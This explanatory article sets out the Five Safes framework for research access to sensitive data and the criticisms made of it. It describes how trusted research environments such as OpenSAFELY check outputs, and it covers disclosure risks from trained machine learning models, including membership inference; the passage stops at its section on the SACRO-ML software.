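# The Five Safes framework for access to sensitive data and its use for access to AI models

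## What the Five Safes are and how they work together

The Five Safes is a framework for deciding who may use sensitive data for research, and on what terms. It divides the decision into five dimensions: projects, people, settings, data and outputs. Statistical offices, tax departments, health bodies and university archives in many countries use it. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) reported that the UK government built its new 2026 guidance on human genomic data around the framework.

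The Five Safes framework addresses an old problem. A study of how a drug affects patients over twenty years, or of whether a subsidy made firms more productive, needs microdata, meaning one record per patient or per firm. The more detail each record contains, the more a researcher can learn from it, but the easier it is to recognise people. Removing names does little to hide someone with a rare disease in a small town. A data custodian, the body that holds the data and is responsible for their use, can blur the records until nobody is recognisable, but they may then be of little use. Or it can keep the detail and control who sees it, where, and for what purpose.

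### Origin and the five questions

Felix Ritchie devised the framework at the UK Office for National Statistics in the winter of 2002–03. The Office was planning a secure facility, the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, where academics could analyse survey returns from businesses. Anonymising these records destroys almost everything a researcher wants from them. An early account, *Access to business microdata in the UK* (Ritchie, 2005), has only four dimensions. Projects should not embarrass the Office or damage its ability to produce statistics. Researchers should be people the Office could trust. The setting should prevent anyone from removing data, on purpose or by accident. Outputs should carry no risk of disclosure, which means releasing information that identifies a person or organisation or reveals a fact about them. "Safe data" was missing because the laboratory held detailed records by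 design. The Office added it around 2007, when it wanted one scheme to cover everything it released, including open files.

For years people called the framework the "VML security model", after the laboratory. According to *Five Safes* (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, 2016), the present name comes from a Google search that somebody in New Zealand made in 2013.

The working paper by Desai and colleagues was the first detailed account of the framework, and it was partly meant to correct a misreading. Green and Ritchie (2023) recall in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* that organisations had begun to take the name literally. These organisations thought that a solution had to be safe, in the ordinary sense of the word, on every dimension, and that a setting that was not "safe" must be unsafe. Desai and colleagues replied that safety in the framework is "a measure, not a state".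 "Safe data", for example, is the dimension on which a custodian rates the data, and the data may rate very low. The questions are roughly as follows.

| Dimension | Question | What it takes in |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | Law, ethics, public benefit |
| Safe people | Can the custodian trust the researchers to use the data properly? | Knowledge, skills, incentives |
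| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | Physical and technical barriers, supervision, audit |
| Safe data | Do the data themselves carry a disclosure risk? | Identifiers, level of detail |
| Safe outputs | Could the results disclose anything? | Tables, statistical estimates, quotations |

### One question at a time, then all of them

Desai and colleagues say that a custodian should first consider each question separately, as far as possible, assuming that everything else needed is in place. The custodian should then judge the arrangement as a whole.

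A short dialogue illustrates the first precept. A statistical office has to decide whether researchers may use "Dataset X" for epidemiology, and somebody answers that it depends on the facility. But the ethics of a use shouldn't depend on the technology that runs the analysis. The office tries "yes, if the facilities are appropriate", which still avoids a decision in principle. It moves on to "yes, assuming that appropriate facilities exist", then to yes assuming all other conditions are in place, and finally to a plain yes. By then the discussion is about what makes a research project valid, which is what the office needed to settle. The answer may still depend on the research question, but only because that is part of the projects dimension.

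One reason to consider each safe separately is practical. Ritchie's *The 'Five Safes'* (2017) describes meetings in which statisticians want to talk about protecting the data, IT staff want to specify the environment first, and data collectors worry about who the users will be. If each question can be answered only after the others, nobody can decide anything. There is also a logical reason. If the office calls a project valid only because its researchers have taken a certain course, then rewriting the course changes the project's validity, even though neither the law nor the ethics has changed.

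The second precept is to consider the five elements together. If no secure facility exists for Dataset X, the office should refuse access and give settings as the reason. Its view that epidemiology is a proper use of the data still stands and can be relied on if a facility is built later. Green and Ritchie would also have the custodian check earlier assumptions at this stage. For example, an IT designer may have assumed that users can learn to use her system properly, and the custodian would check whether that still holds for the system she actually built.

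### One dataset, released three ways

This is easiest to see in Green and Ritchie's comparison of the controls a custodian might put on three versions of the same dataset.

| Release | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open data | None | None | None | None | Very high: full anonymisation |
| Licensed download | Some: online application | Some: licence | Some: online guidance | None | High: for example, little geographical detail |
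| Secure facility | High: application with human review | High: compulsory training | High: isolated environment | High: staff review every output | Minimal: de-identification only |

The custodian of an open file has no idea who will download it or why, so all the protection has to come from the data itself. A licensed file goes to the researcher's own computer under conditions. The custodian has some confidence in the users but expects mistakes, so it removes detail to allow for them. The secure facility in the last row, now called a trusted research environment (TRE), is a computing facility where approved researchers analyse sensitive data without taking copies away. Staff remove names and other direct identifiers but leave the records otherwise nearly whole. *Using the Five Safes*, on the framework's own website, says that data in a TRE can be very "unsafe" but still be used safely.

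Desai and colleagues decline to rank such arrangements. They compare them to restaurants, where a Michelin-starred dining room may be the best by gastronomic standards but cannot compete with a kebab van by the taxi rank at half past two in the morning. A question marked "none" in the table is still relevant. Ritchie wants the custodian of an open file to state that the projects dimension is uncontrolled, because this makes the custodian acknowledge a limit it has accepted.

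The middle row is in dispute. Some people fear that new technology could reverse the de-identification of licensed files, and they want all individual-level data moved into TREs. Welpton, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Defending the Data Access Spectrum*, object that academic research still relies mainly on licensed files. The UK Data Service, a national archive, reports far more use of them than of its TRE, and students and overseas researchers often cannot get access to a TRE. This is good evidence of how closing the middle tier would harm research, but it doesn't show how likely re-identification is.

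The comparison also helps to explain why Desai and colleagues would settle the level of detail in the data last. Controls on projects, people, settings and outputs take time and money, but the research can still go ahead, whereas removing detail makes some research impossible. They therefore advise a custodian to work out who needs the data, for what and where, and only then to remove as much detail as the remaining risk requires. They call data the "residual" dimension. One data owner objected to a paper entitled "Safe use, not safe data", replying in effect that data must always be safe. British law has nonetheless moved towards the residual approach. The Digital Economy Act 2017 provides for accrediting projects, people, settings and outputs and, in Green and Ritchie's reading, leaves data as the remainder.

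Ritchie suggests this order, but it does not always work. Sometimes the level of detail in the data is fixed before anyone plans the access, and the other controls have to adjust to it. Cost can also justify a different order. Anonymising a file is a one-off expense, whereas vetting, training and output checks continue for as long as people use the data, so an anonymised version may well do more good when a file has thousands of potential users.

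### Equaliser or house of cards

Steve McEachern of the Australian Data Archive likened the framework to a graphic equaliser, the row of sliders on a sound system that a listener adjusts until the whole sounds right. Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, think a house of cards would be a better comparison, because the dimensions depend on one another and a weakness in one is more likely to undermine the others than to be offset by them.

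They test the idea on a researcher whom nobody has vetted closely, asking whether the custodian can make up for that with other controls. A stricter setting is little help, because the strictest facilities admit only well-vetted people, and a remote facility relies on its users not to record the screen. Even in a guarded room, a person can memorise a few figures. A stricter project review relies on the researcher's own description, and banning her afterwards does not undo the harm. Blurring the data further makes it less useful, and the added protection is hard to quantify. Output checks also depend on the researcher unless the custodian runs them itself.

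Safe people also depend on safe settings. Culnane and colleagues point out that many breaches of trust come from curiosity about a neighbour or partner, and that whether people give in to it depends largely on their chance of getting caught. Regular audits therefore make people less likely to misuse data. A recent leak fits this explanation. UK Biobank (2026), which holds health and genetic data on volunteers, traced one export of records to a temporary hospital employee who had entered its research platform through a registered researcher's account.

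Their other complaint is that the framework has no security property, meaning no statement of what an arrangement protects against. Cryptographers rate a key of a given length as secure until a certain date against an attacker of a certain strength, but a custodian can answer all five questions and declare its data safe without specifying anything similar. Culnane and colleagues compare this to a cyclist who puts on a helmet and a bright jacket and checks the brakes, when the greatest danger is a drunk or distracted driver. For data, the comparable danger is another dataset, held by someone else, that an intruder can link to the released one. New datasets like this keep appearing, while the assessment typically happens once. The word "safe" makes this worse because it gives people more confidence than "low risk" would.

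Culnane and colleagues would rely where they can on differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics so that any one person's record can change the probability of any given result only slightly. A number called ε, the privacy budget, sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection. Culnane and colleagues argue that a custodian who releases aggregate statistics this way no longer needs the Five Safes. This goes too far, because although the guarantee is exact, someone still has to decide how strong it should be, and that decision depends on the considerations the Five Safes already lists. In *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026), an article first published in 2020, James Bailie places the technique within the outputs dimension and asks how a statistical office should choose ε. Medical records call for a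 small value, innocuous data can take a large one, and the choice also depends on how far the office trusts the users.

### The reply, and what it leaves open

Green and Ritchie reply that Culnane and colleagues attack a straw man by treating "safe" as an absolute standard and then showing that no such standard exists. This is only partly fair. Culnane and colleagues do say that the wording suggests an absolute state, but they also describe safety as a position on a continuum. Their objection is that nobody has specified the continuum, so replying that safety is a scale doesn't answer it.

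On dependence there is less disagreement than the tone suggests. Green and Ritchie write that independence is one of the few things the dimensions definitely do not have, and they turn the point against anyone who wants to calculate trade-offs. Take only people and settings. A simple trade-off assumes that

safe use = f(people, settings),

so that a custodian can give up some of one for more of the other. In practice the chance that a user makes a mistake depends on the IT system, and the strength of the IT controls depends on how well the user has learned to work with them:

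safe use = f(people given settings, settings given people).

Nobody knows the values that would go into the second formula. All this is hard to reconcile with the 2016 paper, whose first precept is headed "Dimensions are independent". The most charitable reading is that the questions can be answered separately even though the risks affect one another. The office can decide whether epidemiology is a proper use of Dataset X before it has chosen a facility, even though the danger a given researcher poses will depend on the facility. That is enough for the dialogue, but the equaliser analogy works only if the risks are independent too, because sliders that move one another are no good for balancing sound.

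Green and Ritchie also say there is no common measure of risk. Even the field's most exact estimates of the probability of re-identifying someone in a given file depend on the analyst's assumptions about the attacker's motives, time and access to other data. These estimates help compare two ways of protecting the same file, but they can't be compared with the value of a project or the honesty of a researcher.

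Historically, the framework seems to have supported defence in depth, the practice of layering protections so that one can fail without disaster, despite the criticism that it discourages this. *Secure access to confidential microdata* (Ritchie, 2008) describes overlapping controls for each identified risk at the Virtual Microdata Laboratory. Controls on projects, people and settings guarded against deliberate misuse, while controls on settings and outputs guarded against accidents. These layers offer less protection than they appear to against a determined insider. The vetting has by assumption failed and the insider wrote the project description, so only the setting remains. Ritchie had conceded in 2005 that no setting stops a researcher from remembering what she has seen, which he called an irreducible risk.

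How much it matters depends on how common such insiders are. Desai and colleagues report that most breaches by academics are mistakes, and that most of the rest come from people who found a rule inconvenient and did not want to identify anybody. If so, Culnane and colleagues have based their test on a rare kind of insider. But the record of breaches is limited evidence, because it leaves out anyone who memorises a figure and keeps quiet about it.

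The largest gap in the reply concerns the second precept. If the dimensions interact and no measure covers them all, a custodian needs a way to tell a sufficient combination from an insufficient one, and Green and Ritchie offer no procedure for this. They even make up a dreadful plan, in which the custodian skips the ethics, gives the data to people it trusts and leaves the detail in because it found nobody it knew in the data, and they grant that this too is "using the Five Safes". They blame the implementation and not the framework, which is reasonable, but it follows that an organisation's claim to follow the Five Safes is almost no evidence of how well it protects anyone. People whom Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation consulted for *Public engagement and social licence* (2024) had a similar worry. They praised the framework's flexibility but were uneasy that organisations police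 their own use of it. The nearest thing to a procedure comes from Michael Boniface and colleagues at Southampton, whose work Green and Ritchie describe. Boniface and his colleagues look for "red lines", such as a rule that only fully anonymised data may go out without restrictions. Red lines can exclude the worst combinations, but the custodian must still use its own judgement on the rest.

### The framework as a privacy norm

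In *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, Bailie and Gong (2025) suggest that looking for a total risk score may be a mistake. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the legitimate norms of its context. For example, a doctor may properly share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. The theory describes any flow by its sender, its recipient, the subjects and type of the information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the conditions under which the information travels.

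Research access usually involves two such flows. Data go from the custodian to the researchers, and outputs later go from the researchers or the custodian to the public. Bailie and Gong map the Five Safes onto these flows. "People" are the recipients of the first flow, "data" are what travels in the first, and "outputs" are what travels in the second. "Projects" and "settings" specify much of the transmission principle, which the general theory leaves vague.

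Contextual integrity helps explain why custodians may accept looser controls elsewhere when a project is of great public interest, as they routinely do. This makes no sense as risk assessment, because a worthy purpose does not reduce the chance of a leak, but it makes good sense as a judgement about whether a data flow is appropriate. On this view, the custodian has to ask whether people would accept the arrangement as legitimate, rather than add five risks together. Researchers on contextual integrity can use surveys and interviews to find out.

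This gives the joint judgement a clearer aim and some evidence. It does not answer Culnane and colleagues' security criticism, since a data flow that everybody finds appropriate can still leak, and Bailie and Gong accept that the five dimensions come without measures. Their mapping also shows some gaps in the framework. The framework does not specify who sends the outputs to the public or which public receives them, so it treats a front-page statistic the same as one shared only with a business lobby. It also does not assess the custodian's own legitimacy, because the custodian does the assessing.

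Others have tried to fill gaps by adding dimensions. The Australian Computer Society proposed safe organisations, lifecycle, outcomes, use and response (the last for dealing with accidents), and also asked whether AI systems need a separate category. A British health data alliance proposed "safe return", for sending results back to clinicians who can re-identify the patient and act on the results. Green and Ritchie think most of these matters fit within the existing five, and that adding dimensions makes it harder to say which question each one covers. Humpherson, in *success and potential evolution of the 5 safes model of data access* (2024), would only change "projects" to "programmes", so that a researcher linking wealth to health would not have to apply again for each new variable.

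## How trusted research environments apply the five controls

OpenSAFELY is a TRE through which researchers can analyse the general practice records of more than 99% of England's population (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, *OpenSAFELY*, 2024). A team at the University of Oxford developed it during the COVID-19 pandemic. It runs inside the data centres of TPP and EMIS, two companies that supply record systems to general practices.

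Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know whether people with a rare lung disease were more likely than others to be hospitalised with COVID-19. Other people must approve her project, training, code and results before she can publish her findings.

### Approving the project

A researcher starts with an application that sets out her question, her methods, the outputs she expects and why she needs OpenSAFELY to produce them. OpenSAFELY's information governance team reads the application first. NHS England, which is legally responsible for the data, then decides whether to approve it. *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY*, an article by Oxford's Bennett Institute, describes this procedure as it stood in 2023.

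The reviewers ask whether the available data can answer the question, which of the many linked datasets the project needs, and whether the law allows the project. In 2023 the legal basis was a government notice that covered only COVID-19 work, so a study of anything else would have failed on legal grounds, regardless of its quality. Patients have not consented to each study, so a research project also needs approval from an NHS research ethics committee. An audit or evaluation of a health service needs a senior sponsor in the health system who vouches for its usefulness. OpenSAFELY publishes a plain-language summary of every approved project.

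Reviewers can make mistakes by refusing projects as well as by approving them. Desai and colleagues ask what a statistical office should do with a project that might criticise the office itself or make the people in the data look bad, but leave the question open. They point out that stricter review mainly lowers the custodian's risk. It can raise the risk that useful research never happens, which public bodies rarely take into account. If patients with the lung disease really were in more danger, their doctors would not learn of it if the project were refused, and probably nobody would blame the reviewers.

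A project can also drift from its stated purpose after it is approved. UK Biobank's list of misuses to guard against includes researchers using data they obtained for one health question to study another. *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* (Churches, Green and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian platform for building TREs. At the University of New South Wales, which developed the platform, a project's ethics approval must list every dataset it will use, and its workspace has an expiry or review date that matches the approval. OpenSAFELY relies more on public scrutiny. It publishes a log of all code run against patient records, so outsiders can compare what researchers did with what they said they would do.

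### Training the researcher

The epidemiologist must also pass Safe Researcher Training, which the Office for National Statistics and the UK Data Service provide. It covers data security, her personal responsibilities, and how to spot and reduce the risk of disclosure in her results. She signs an agreement on how she will use the data. She must also show that she has worked with health records before and can write well-documented code. This requirement also helps security. Desai and colleagues warn that people who cannot manage the analysis get frustrated and are more tempted to share their access with someone who can.

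Many custodians prefer to frighten researchers with legal penalties. Desai and colleagues think this misreads how breaches happen, since most are mistakes and the next largest group comes from researchers who broke a rule they found inconvenient. Threats do little to prevent mistakes. They are also not very credible, since Desai and colleagues knew of no national statistical office that had ever prosecuted a researcher for misusing data. Researchers take the prospect of a disciplinary hearing, or of losing access to data or funding, much more seriously.

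Desai and colleagues prefer training that explains why the rules exist, so that researchers share the custodian's aims. A custodian who trusts its researchers can then run a less restrictive facility, which gives researchers less reason to look for ways round the restrictions. Desai and colleagues also warn against judging people by job title or publications. Data professionals have the impression that seniority is a poor guide to trustworthiness, and that senior people may even be slightly less trustworthy.

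These claims rest largely on practitioners' experience. Desai and colleagues give no count of breaches, and they base their remark about seniority on conversations with colleagues. Still, people who run secure facilities see many researchers at work, and some of what UK Biobank has found since fits their account. Journals commonly ask researchers to publish their code, and UK Biobank reports that some have accidentally included participants' records when posting it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Training about criminal penalties would have done little to prevent these accidents.

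### Preparing the records and running the analysis

In a typical TRE, the researcher logs in to a remote desktop to work on de-identified records. In TREs built on ERICA, for example, each project gets an isolated workspace of virtual Windows or Linux machines, with no ordinary internet access and no way to copy text out through the clipboard. Files can enter or leave only through a channel where someone must approve them. Churches and colleagues note that the project's chief investigator may be the one who approves them, although the host institution decides who checks for disclosure.

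The researcher can still read what is on her screen, and de-identified records may reveal who someone is, as in Desai and colleagues' example of a 109-year-old man living in Brussels. Supervision is of limited help because, they say, facilities don't usually monitor their CCTV regularly. They think electronic supervision and audit logs can work much better.

OpenSAFELY does not show her the records at all. It divides the data into four levels.

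| Level | Contents | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original health records | Developers at the companies that hold the records |
| 2 | Copy with codes in place of identities | A few OpenSAFELY engineers |
| 3 | Extracts for particular studies, still one record per patient | A few OpenSAFELY staff, to check quality |
| 4 | Aggregate results | The study's researchers |

The epidemiologist begins outside the secure environment. She uses a query language called ehrQL to define which patients she wants and which facts about them, with a list of the clinical codes that count as the lung disease she is studying. The software then generates dummy data with the same structure as the real dataset but no real patients. She writes and corrects her analysis using the dummy data. When the code works, she submits it to run on the secure servers, where it extracts and analyses the real dataset.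 She then logs in to a remote desktop, where she can see only her tables and graphs.

This design removes most of the risk that a researcher will remember what she has seen, a risk Ritchie called irreducible in 2005. She still sees her results before anyone has checked them, so a very small count could tell her something about a patient. The design also makes accidents like those on GitHub much less likely, because code written without patient data doesn't contain any. Staff in an ordinary TRE have to inspect every script before it leaves, whereas OpenSAFELY can publish all of its users' code and does so within a year of running it.

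She gives up some freedom in return. She can't scroll through the records to find out why a number looks odd, and she can use only the variables that OpenSAFELY has prepared. She can use dummy data to check that a program runs, but not that she has chosen the right clinical codes. Nab and colleagues cite a replication whose sample size differed by 26% from that of the original published study, partly because the original researchers had not specified their codes for a lung disease. Such an error harms the science but not patients' privacy, and none of the five controls is designed to catch it.

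### Checking the results

Two trained people independently check each of her results before it leaves OpenSAFELY. They look for ways a reader could identify a person from a statistic. If a table gives the age group and HIV status of the one patient with the lung disease in a small town, a neighbour may learn that patient's HIV status. The usual protection is a minimum count for every cell of a table, often ten people. Totals need a further test. If one firm accounts for nearly all the sales in an industry, the industry's total reveals roughly what that firm sold, even if the total includes many small firms.

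Many statistics carry almost no risk of revealing a person's data. A regression coefficient, which estimates how strongly one variable is associated with another, normally combines so many records that nobody can extract a single one. Desai and colleagues recommend sorting outputs by type so that checkers can focus on the risky ones. Tables of counts are risky, and so are maximums and minimums, since the highest income in a group is a particular person's income.

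A custodian can apply the minimum of ten as a fixed rule, which is quick, can be automated, and requires little statistical skill from the checker. But a fixed rule takes no account of context. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, compare two tables that each contain a zero. One shows that nobody in a region earned more than a certain sum, which reveals something about everyone who lives there. The other shows that nobody born without a certain organ had cancer of that organ. A fixed rule on zeros would treat both tables the same way, so it would either block the harmless one or release the harmful one.

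The alternative is to treat ten as a rule of thumb, so that the checker may release a smaller count or block a larger one. A researcher who wants an exception has to show that the output discloses nothing, that it matters, and that the case is unusual. The checker makes the final decision, and both need training for this to work. Desai and colleagues recommend the approach for research and call it "demonstrably more efficient and safer" when combined with sorting by type. For efficiency, they cite a report that the first such system cost about a tenth as much to run as comparable European ones and responded faster. Their evidence on safety is weaker, because they also say that accidental breaches are almost non-existent, which makes it hard to show that any method has fewer of them.

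### When two safe tables make an unsafe pair

Suppose the epidemiologist asks to release two tables on patients with the lung disease in one district. One covers all ages and the other leaves out people over 90. A reader knows that only one of the patients, his neighbour, is over 90.

| | Patients | With depression | Without depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 43 | 12 | 31 |
| 90 and under | 42 | 11 | 31 |
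| Difference | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every count in the two tables is above ten, so both pass the threshold. The reader subtracts one table from the other and learns that his neighbour has depression. If the second table had shown 12 people with depression, he would have learned that his neighbour does not have it.

This can happen by accident. TPP rebuilds its OpenSAFELY database every week, and patients can enter or leave it when they change practice, so running the same code twice on a small group could produce such a pair. A checker who saw both tables together would probably notice, but the first table may have been released months earlier or belong to another project.

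Rounding counts to the nearest five sometimes prevents this. Counts of 12 and 11 both become 10, so the tables no longer reveal the neighbour's diagnosis. But 13 and 12 become 15 and 10, and a reader who knows that the tables differ by one patient can still work out that he has the diagnosis. Differential privacy deals with the problem more systematically by adding noise, but the published counts are then no longer exact.

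### Software for the checkers

Checking outputs takes skilled staff, and TREs don't have enough of them. The SACRO toolkit, which Preen and colleagues describe, automates the routine checks. A researcher puts "acro" in front of her usual command for a table or regression, and the software produces the result, tests it and reports any problems immediately. By default, it requires at least ten people in each cell of a table. It also flags a total if the two largest contributors account for more than 90% of it. For a regression, it requires at least ten more observations than the model has coefficients, because an equation fitted to too few observations can come close to reproducing the data.

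In one demonstration, a table of average grant income by year and type of grant had 24 cells, and SACRO blanked seven of them. A researcher can accept this or request an exception and give a reason. The request goes to a human checker, who sees the problem cells marked in red and decides whether to grant it. A "pass" means only that the output has met the minimum tests.

Several British health data services are deploying SACRO, including Public Health Scotland and the SAIL Databank in Wales. Preen and colleagues expect it to cut costs and human error, but they report no measurements of time saved or mistakes caught. SACRO tests each result when the researcher produces it and doesn't compare it with other outputs, so it would pass both of the tables above. A comparison would require finding all the other relevant results, and many organisations have no clear rules for such comparisons. The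 developers are working on ways to flag the risk within a single session, which would help with the epidemiologist's two tables but not with a table from another project.

### A platform without output checks

A 2026 incident at UK Biobank shows what can happen when nobody checks the outputs. On 14 April an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its participants' records were on sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found three listings that appeared to offer such records, including one for data on all 500,000 participants. Alibaba took the listings down, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought anything. The data contained no names or addresses.

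UK Biobank said it followed the Five Safes, but under "safe outputs" it listed only its review of researchers' publications. From 2024 its platform stopped most researchers from downloading the original data files. They could still download anything they had produced themselves, and no person or program checked whether these "results" were participants' records. UK Biobank believes that the people involved in the three cases altered the files and took them out this way. In two of the cases, the person was not a registered researcher and had used a colleague's account.

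This is hard to reconcile with Desai and colleagues' view that a statistical office needs to worry seriously about hostile use only when it puts data on the open internet. UK Biobank is not a statistical office, and three listings are few for a platform with tens of thousands of users. But its own monitoring missed all three, so the low number of known cases is not very reassuring. Its account of the culprits also depends on what their hospitals told it.

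UK Biobank closed the platform and said in June that it would not reopen it without output checks. It estimated that manual checking would take more than 80 full-time staff, and it planned to have an automated system in place by early 2027. The system is mainly meant to stop files that contain individual records, which are much easier to recognise than a pair of tables that together reveal one patient's diagnosis.

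### Analysis across several environments

A study of a rare disease may need records from several TREs, none of which will let its data leave. In federated analysis, the researcher sends the same code to each TRE and combines the results. *Five safes task execution service* (Beck, Lockhart-Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for federated analysis that lets each TRE keep its own rules.

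The researcher submits her analysis to a service that is outside the TREs and never handles the sensitive data. A program inside each TRE regularly fetches new work from this service, so the TRE doesn't have to accept outside connections. That program checks the request against the TRE's list of approved projects and researchers, which it typically updates every ten minutes. If the request passes, the TRE runs the code on its own machines, cut off from outside networks. The results stay inside the TRE until it has reviewed them for disclosure.

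In a test on synthetic records of up to 100,000 people, two simple analyses took 21 to 51 seconds from submission to result. This speed hardly matters with real data, because human review of the outputs takes far longer than every other step, and a study across five TREs has to wait for the slowest of five reviews. Beck and colleagues say SACRO could be connected to the system, and they expect its adoption to depend on when TREs recognise such tools in their own rules.

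Dementias Platform UK, a national research network, already uses the service, and a trial is linking researchers in Britain to two TREs in Singapore. The service's designers considered how someone might attack it but have not yet done a systematic security analysis. The service does not support training machine learning models across sites, because there is no established way to confirm that a model's learned parameters reveal nothing about individuals.

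### Accreditation in law

The more TREs a study involves, the more it helps if they can rely on the same approvals. Two countries have written something like the Five Safes into law, partly through accreditation. Green and Ritchie explain that such laws specify outcomes and leave the methods to accredited bodies, so that technology can change without a new statute. One example is Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which provides for accreditation of everything but the data.

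Green and Ritchie think Australia has gone furthest. Its Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022 requires federal bodies that share data under it to follow five "data sharing principles", which address the same issues as the Five Safes. The accreditation scheme was operating in May 2026, when Churches and colleagues described what it meant for ERICA. The platform already had approval to hold health data from the state of New South Wales, but it was still working towards the separate national accreditation it needed to host federal records of medical services and prescriptions.

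## Machine learning inside research environments

So far the epidemiologist's results have been tables and graphs, which a checker can read. Suppose she now trains a machine learning model in an ordinary TRE to predict which patients with the lung disease will need hospital care. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model's predictions fit the patients' records. Doctors can use the model only if it leaves the TRE, so somebody has to check the model itself as an output.

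### What a checker cannot see

A model is harder to check than a table. A checker can see that a table cell counts only three people, but a model is a file of numbers, sometimes millions, and usually no single number belongs to a single patient. *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 20 TREs in Britain and abroad, none of which had mature procedures for checking models.

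Some of the dangers are easy to find once a checker knows about them. Two common methods, k-nearest neighbours and support vector machines, make predictions by comparing a new patient with patients in the training data, so the saved model must contain some or all of those patients' records. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), from a British programme on infrastructure for sensitive data, warns that some ordinary software also saves the training data in the model file by default. If a model file is nearly as large as the original dataset, it may contain training data.

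Other information is spread across the parameters. A model that is too flexible for its data can overfit, meaning that it fits the peculiarities of individual patients as well as the general pattern. Even simple models are hard to check for this. A decision tree sorts patients into groups, called leaves, based on the answers to a series of questions about them. With some work, a checker could confirm that no leaf holds just one patient. But a random forest combines many trees, and a patient who shares a leaf with others in every tree may still be the only one with that combination of leaves. A dishonest researcher could also hide records in a large, unreadable model file.

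### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out from a trained model whether a given person's record was in its training data. This can work because models often make more confident predictions about records they were trained on than about new ones. For example, an attacker could enter a neighbour's details and check how confident the prediction is. To learn what level of confidence suggests a record was in the training data, the attacker can train imitation models on similar data of their own, where they know which records they used.

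If an epidemiologist trains a model only on people with a lung disease, an attacker who discovers that his neighbour was in the training data learns that the neighbour has the disease. DARE UK gives the example of a model meant to help drug users at risk of insolvency. An employment agency uses the model to work out which job applicants were in the training data, and doesn't interview them.

Suppose the TRE tries such a test on the epidemiologist's model, using 1,000 people from the training data and 1,000 others.

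| | Flagged as in the data | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Not in the training data | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

One common measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of correct answers in the two groups. Here it is (6% + 99%) / 2 = 52.5%, barely better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The test reveals almost nothing about most patients, but 60 of the 70 people it flagged, or about 86%, were in the data. A random choice of 70 people would have included about 35 of them.

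An average is therefore the wrong measure for a custodian. Output checkers don't release a table that has a dangerous cell, even if the other cells are fine. DARE UK recommends also measuring the share of members an attack finds at a very low false alarm rate. In this example, the attack finds 6% of members at a false alarm rate of 1%. In DARE UK's own experiments, some models looked safe on an average measure but were clearly vulnerable on measures of this kind.

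The 86% should also be read with care, because it applies only when half the people tested are in the data. If only 1,000 of an attacker's 100,000 candidates were in the data, the same test would flag 60 members and 990 others, so only about 6% of the flags would be correct. In both cases, a flag multiplies the odds that someone is in the data by six. How much that matters depends on what the attacker already knew. Someone who knows that his neighbour attends a specialist lung clinic, for example, starts with good odds that the neighbour is in the data.

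A test that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. Run on 1,000 training records, it should raise about one flag even if the model leaks nothing. Two or three extra flags would look like chance, so the test could miss a leak that affects several people. The paper recommends that testers first try their methods on cases where the answer is known, and that they state the smallest leak they can detect. Draft guidelines that the European Data Protection Board published in July 2026 treat a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every individual in it, and they apply the same framework to AI models. The limits of these tests therefore matter for European law, because a test that pools many records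 gives little information about any one of them.

### GRAIMATTER's recommendations

DARE UK's recommendations came from GRAIMATTER, an eight-month project on releasing trained models from TREs. The project team included lawyers, ethicists, two public representatives and Felix Ritchie. They grouped their advice by project stage, but most of it can be sorted under the Five Safes.

| Safe | Main recommendations |
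|---|---|
| Projects | Agree before work starts how the model will be released; have ethics and data committees weigh its disclosure risk against its benefits; list released models in a public register |
| People | Train researchers, TRE staff and committee members in the risks; add terms on models to the declaration researchers sign |
| Settings | Provide machine learning software, including versions that discourage risky choices; keep a copy of the code and data behind each released model |
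| Data | Hold some records back from the researchers for testing; for the riskiest kinds of model, consider training on grouped or synthetic data |
| Outputs | Inspect the model file and training code; run simulated attacks; limit queries if the model is not safe enough to hand over |

The TRE needs the held-back records because a simulated attack compares people in the training data with people outside it. If the researchers had every record, the TRE might have nobody outside the training data to use in the comparison. The same records help reveal overfitting, since an overfitted model does worse on them than its makers reported. When several TREs train a model together, none of them holds all the data, so DARE UK wants each TRE to run attacks using its own records before anyone releases the final version.

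For models that store records or have very many parameters, DARE UK suggests adding noise during training to provide differential privacy. A researcher could easily undo much of this protection by training, say, fifty noisy models and releasing the one closest to the noise-free model, so DARE UK wants TRE staff to choose the random numbers that generate the noise. The noise also makes predictions less accurate, sometimes by more than a medical project can accept.

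All this takes expertise that few output checkers have. According to *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (2023), checking models was still "very much a specialist activity". DARE UK suggests that TREs share experts and charge researchers for the extra work. It does not expect any TRE to adopt every recommendation, because the team had analysed worst cases and did not yet know how often real projects come close to them. A literature search found no data breach from a trained model, which DARE UK attributed to the field being new. The lack of known breaches is some reassurance, but an attack could go unnoticed because an attacker with a copy of a model can test it in private.

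### SACRO-ML

The project also produced software, which Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*. Its developers have since built it into SACRO-ML, a companion to the SACRO toolkit, which handles tables and regressions.

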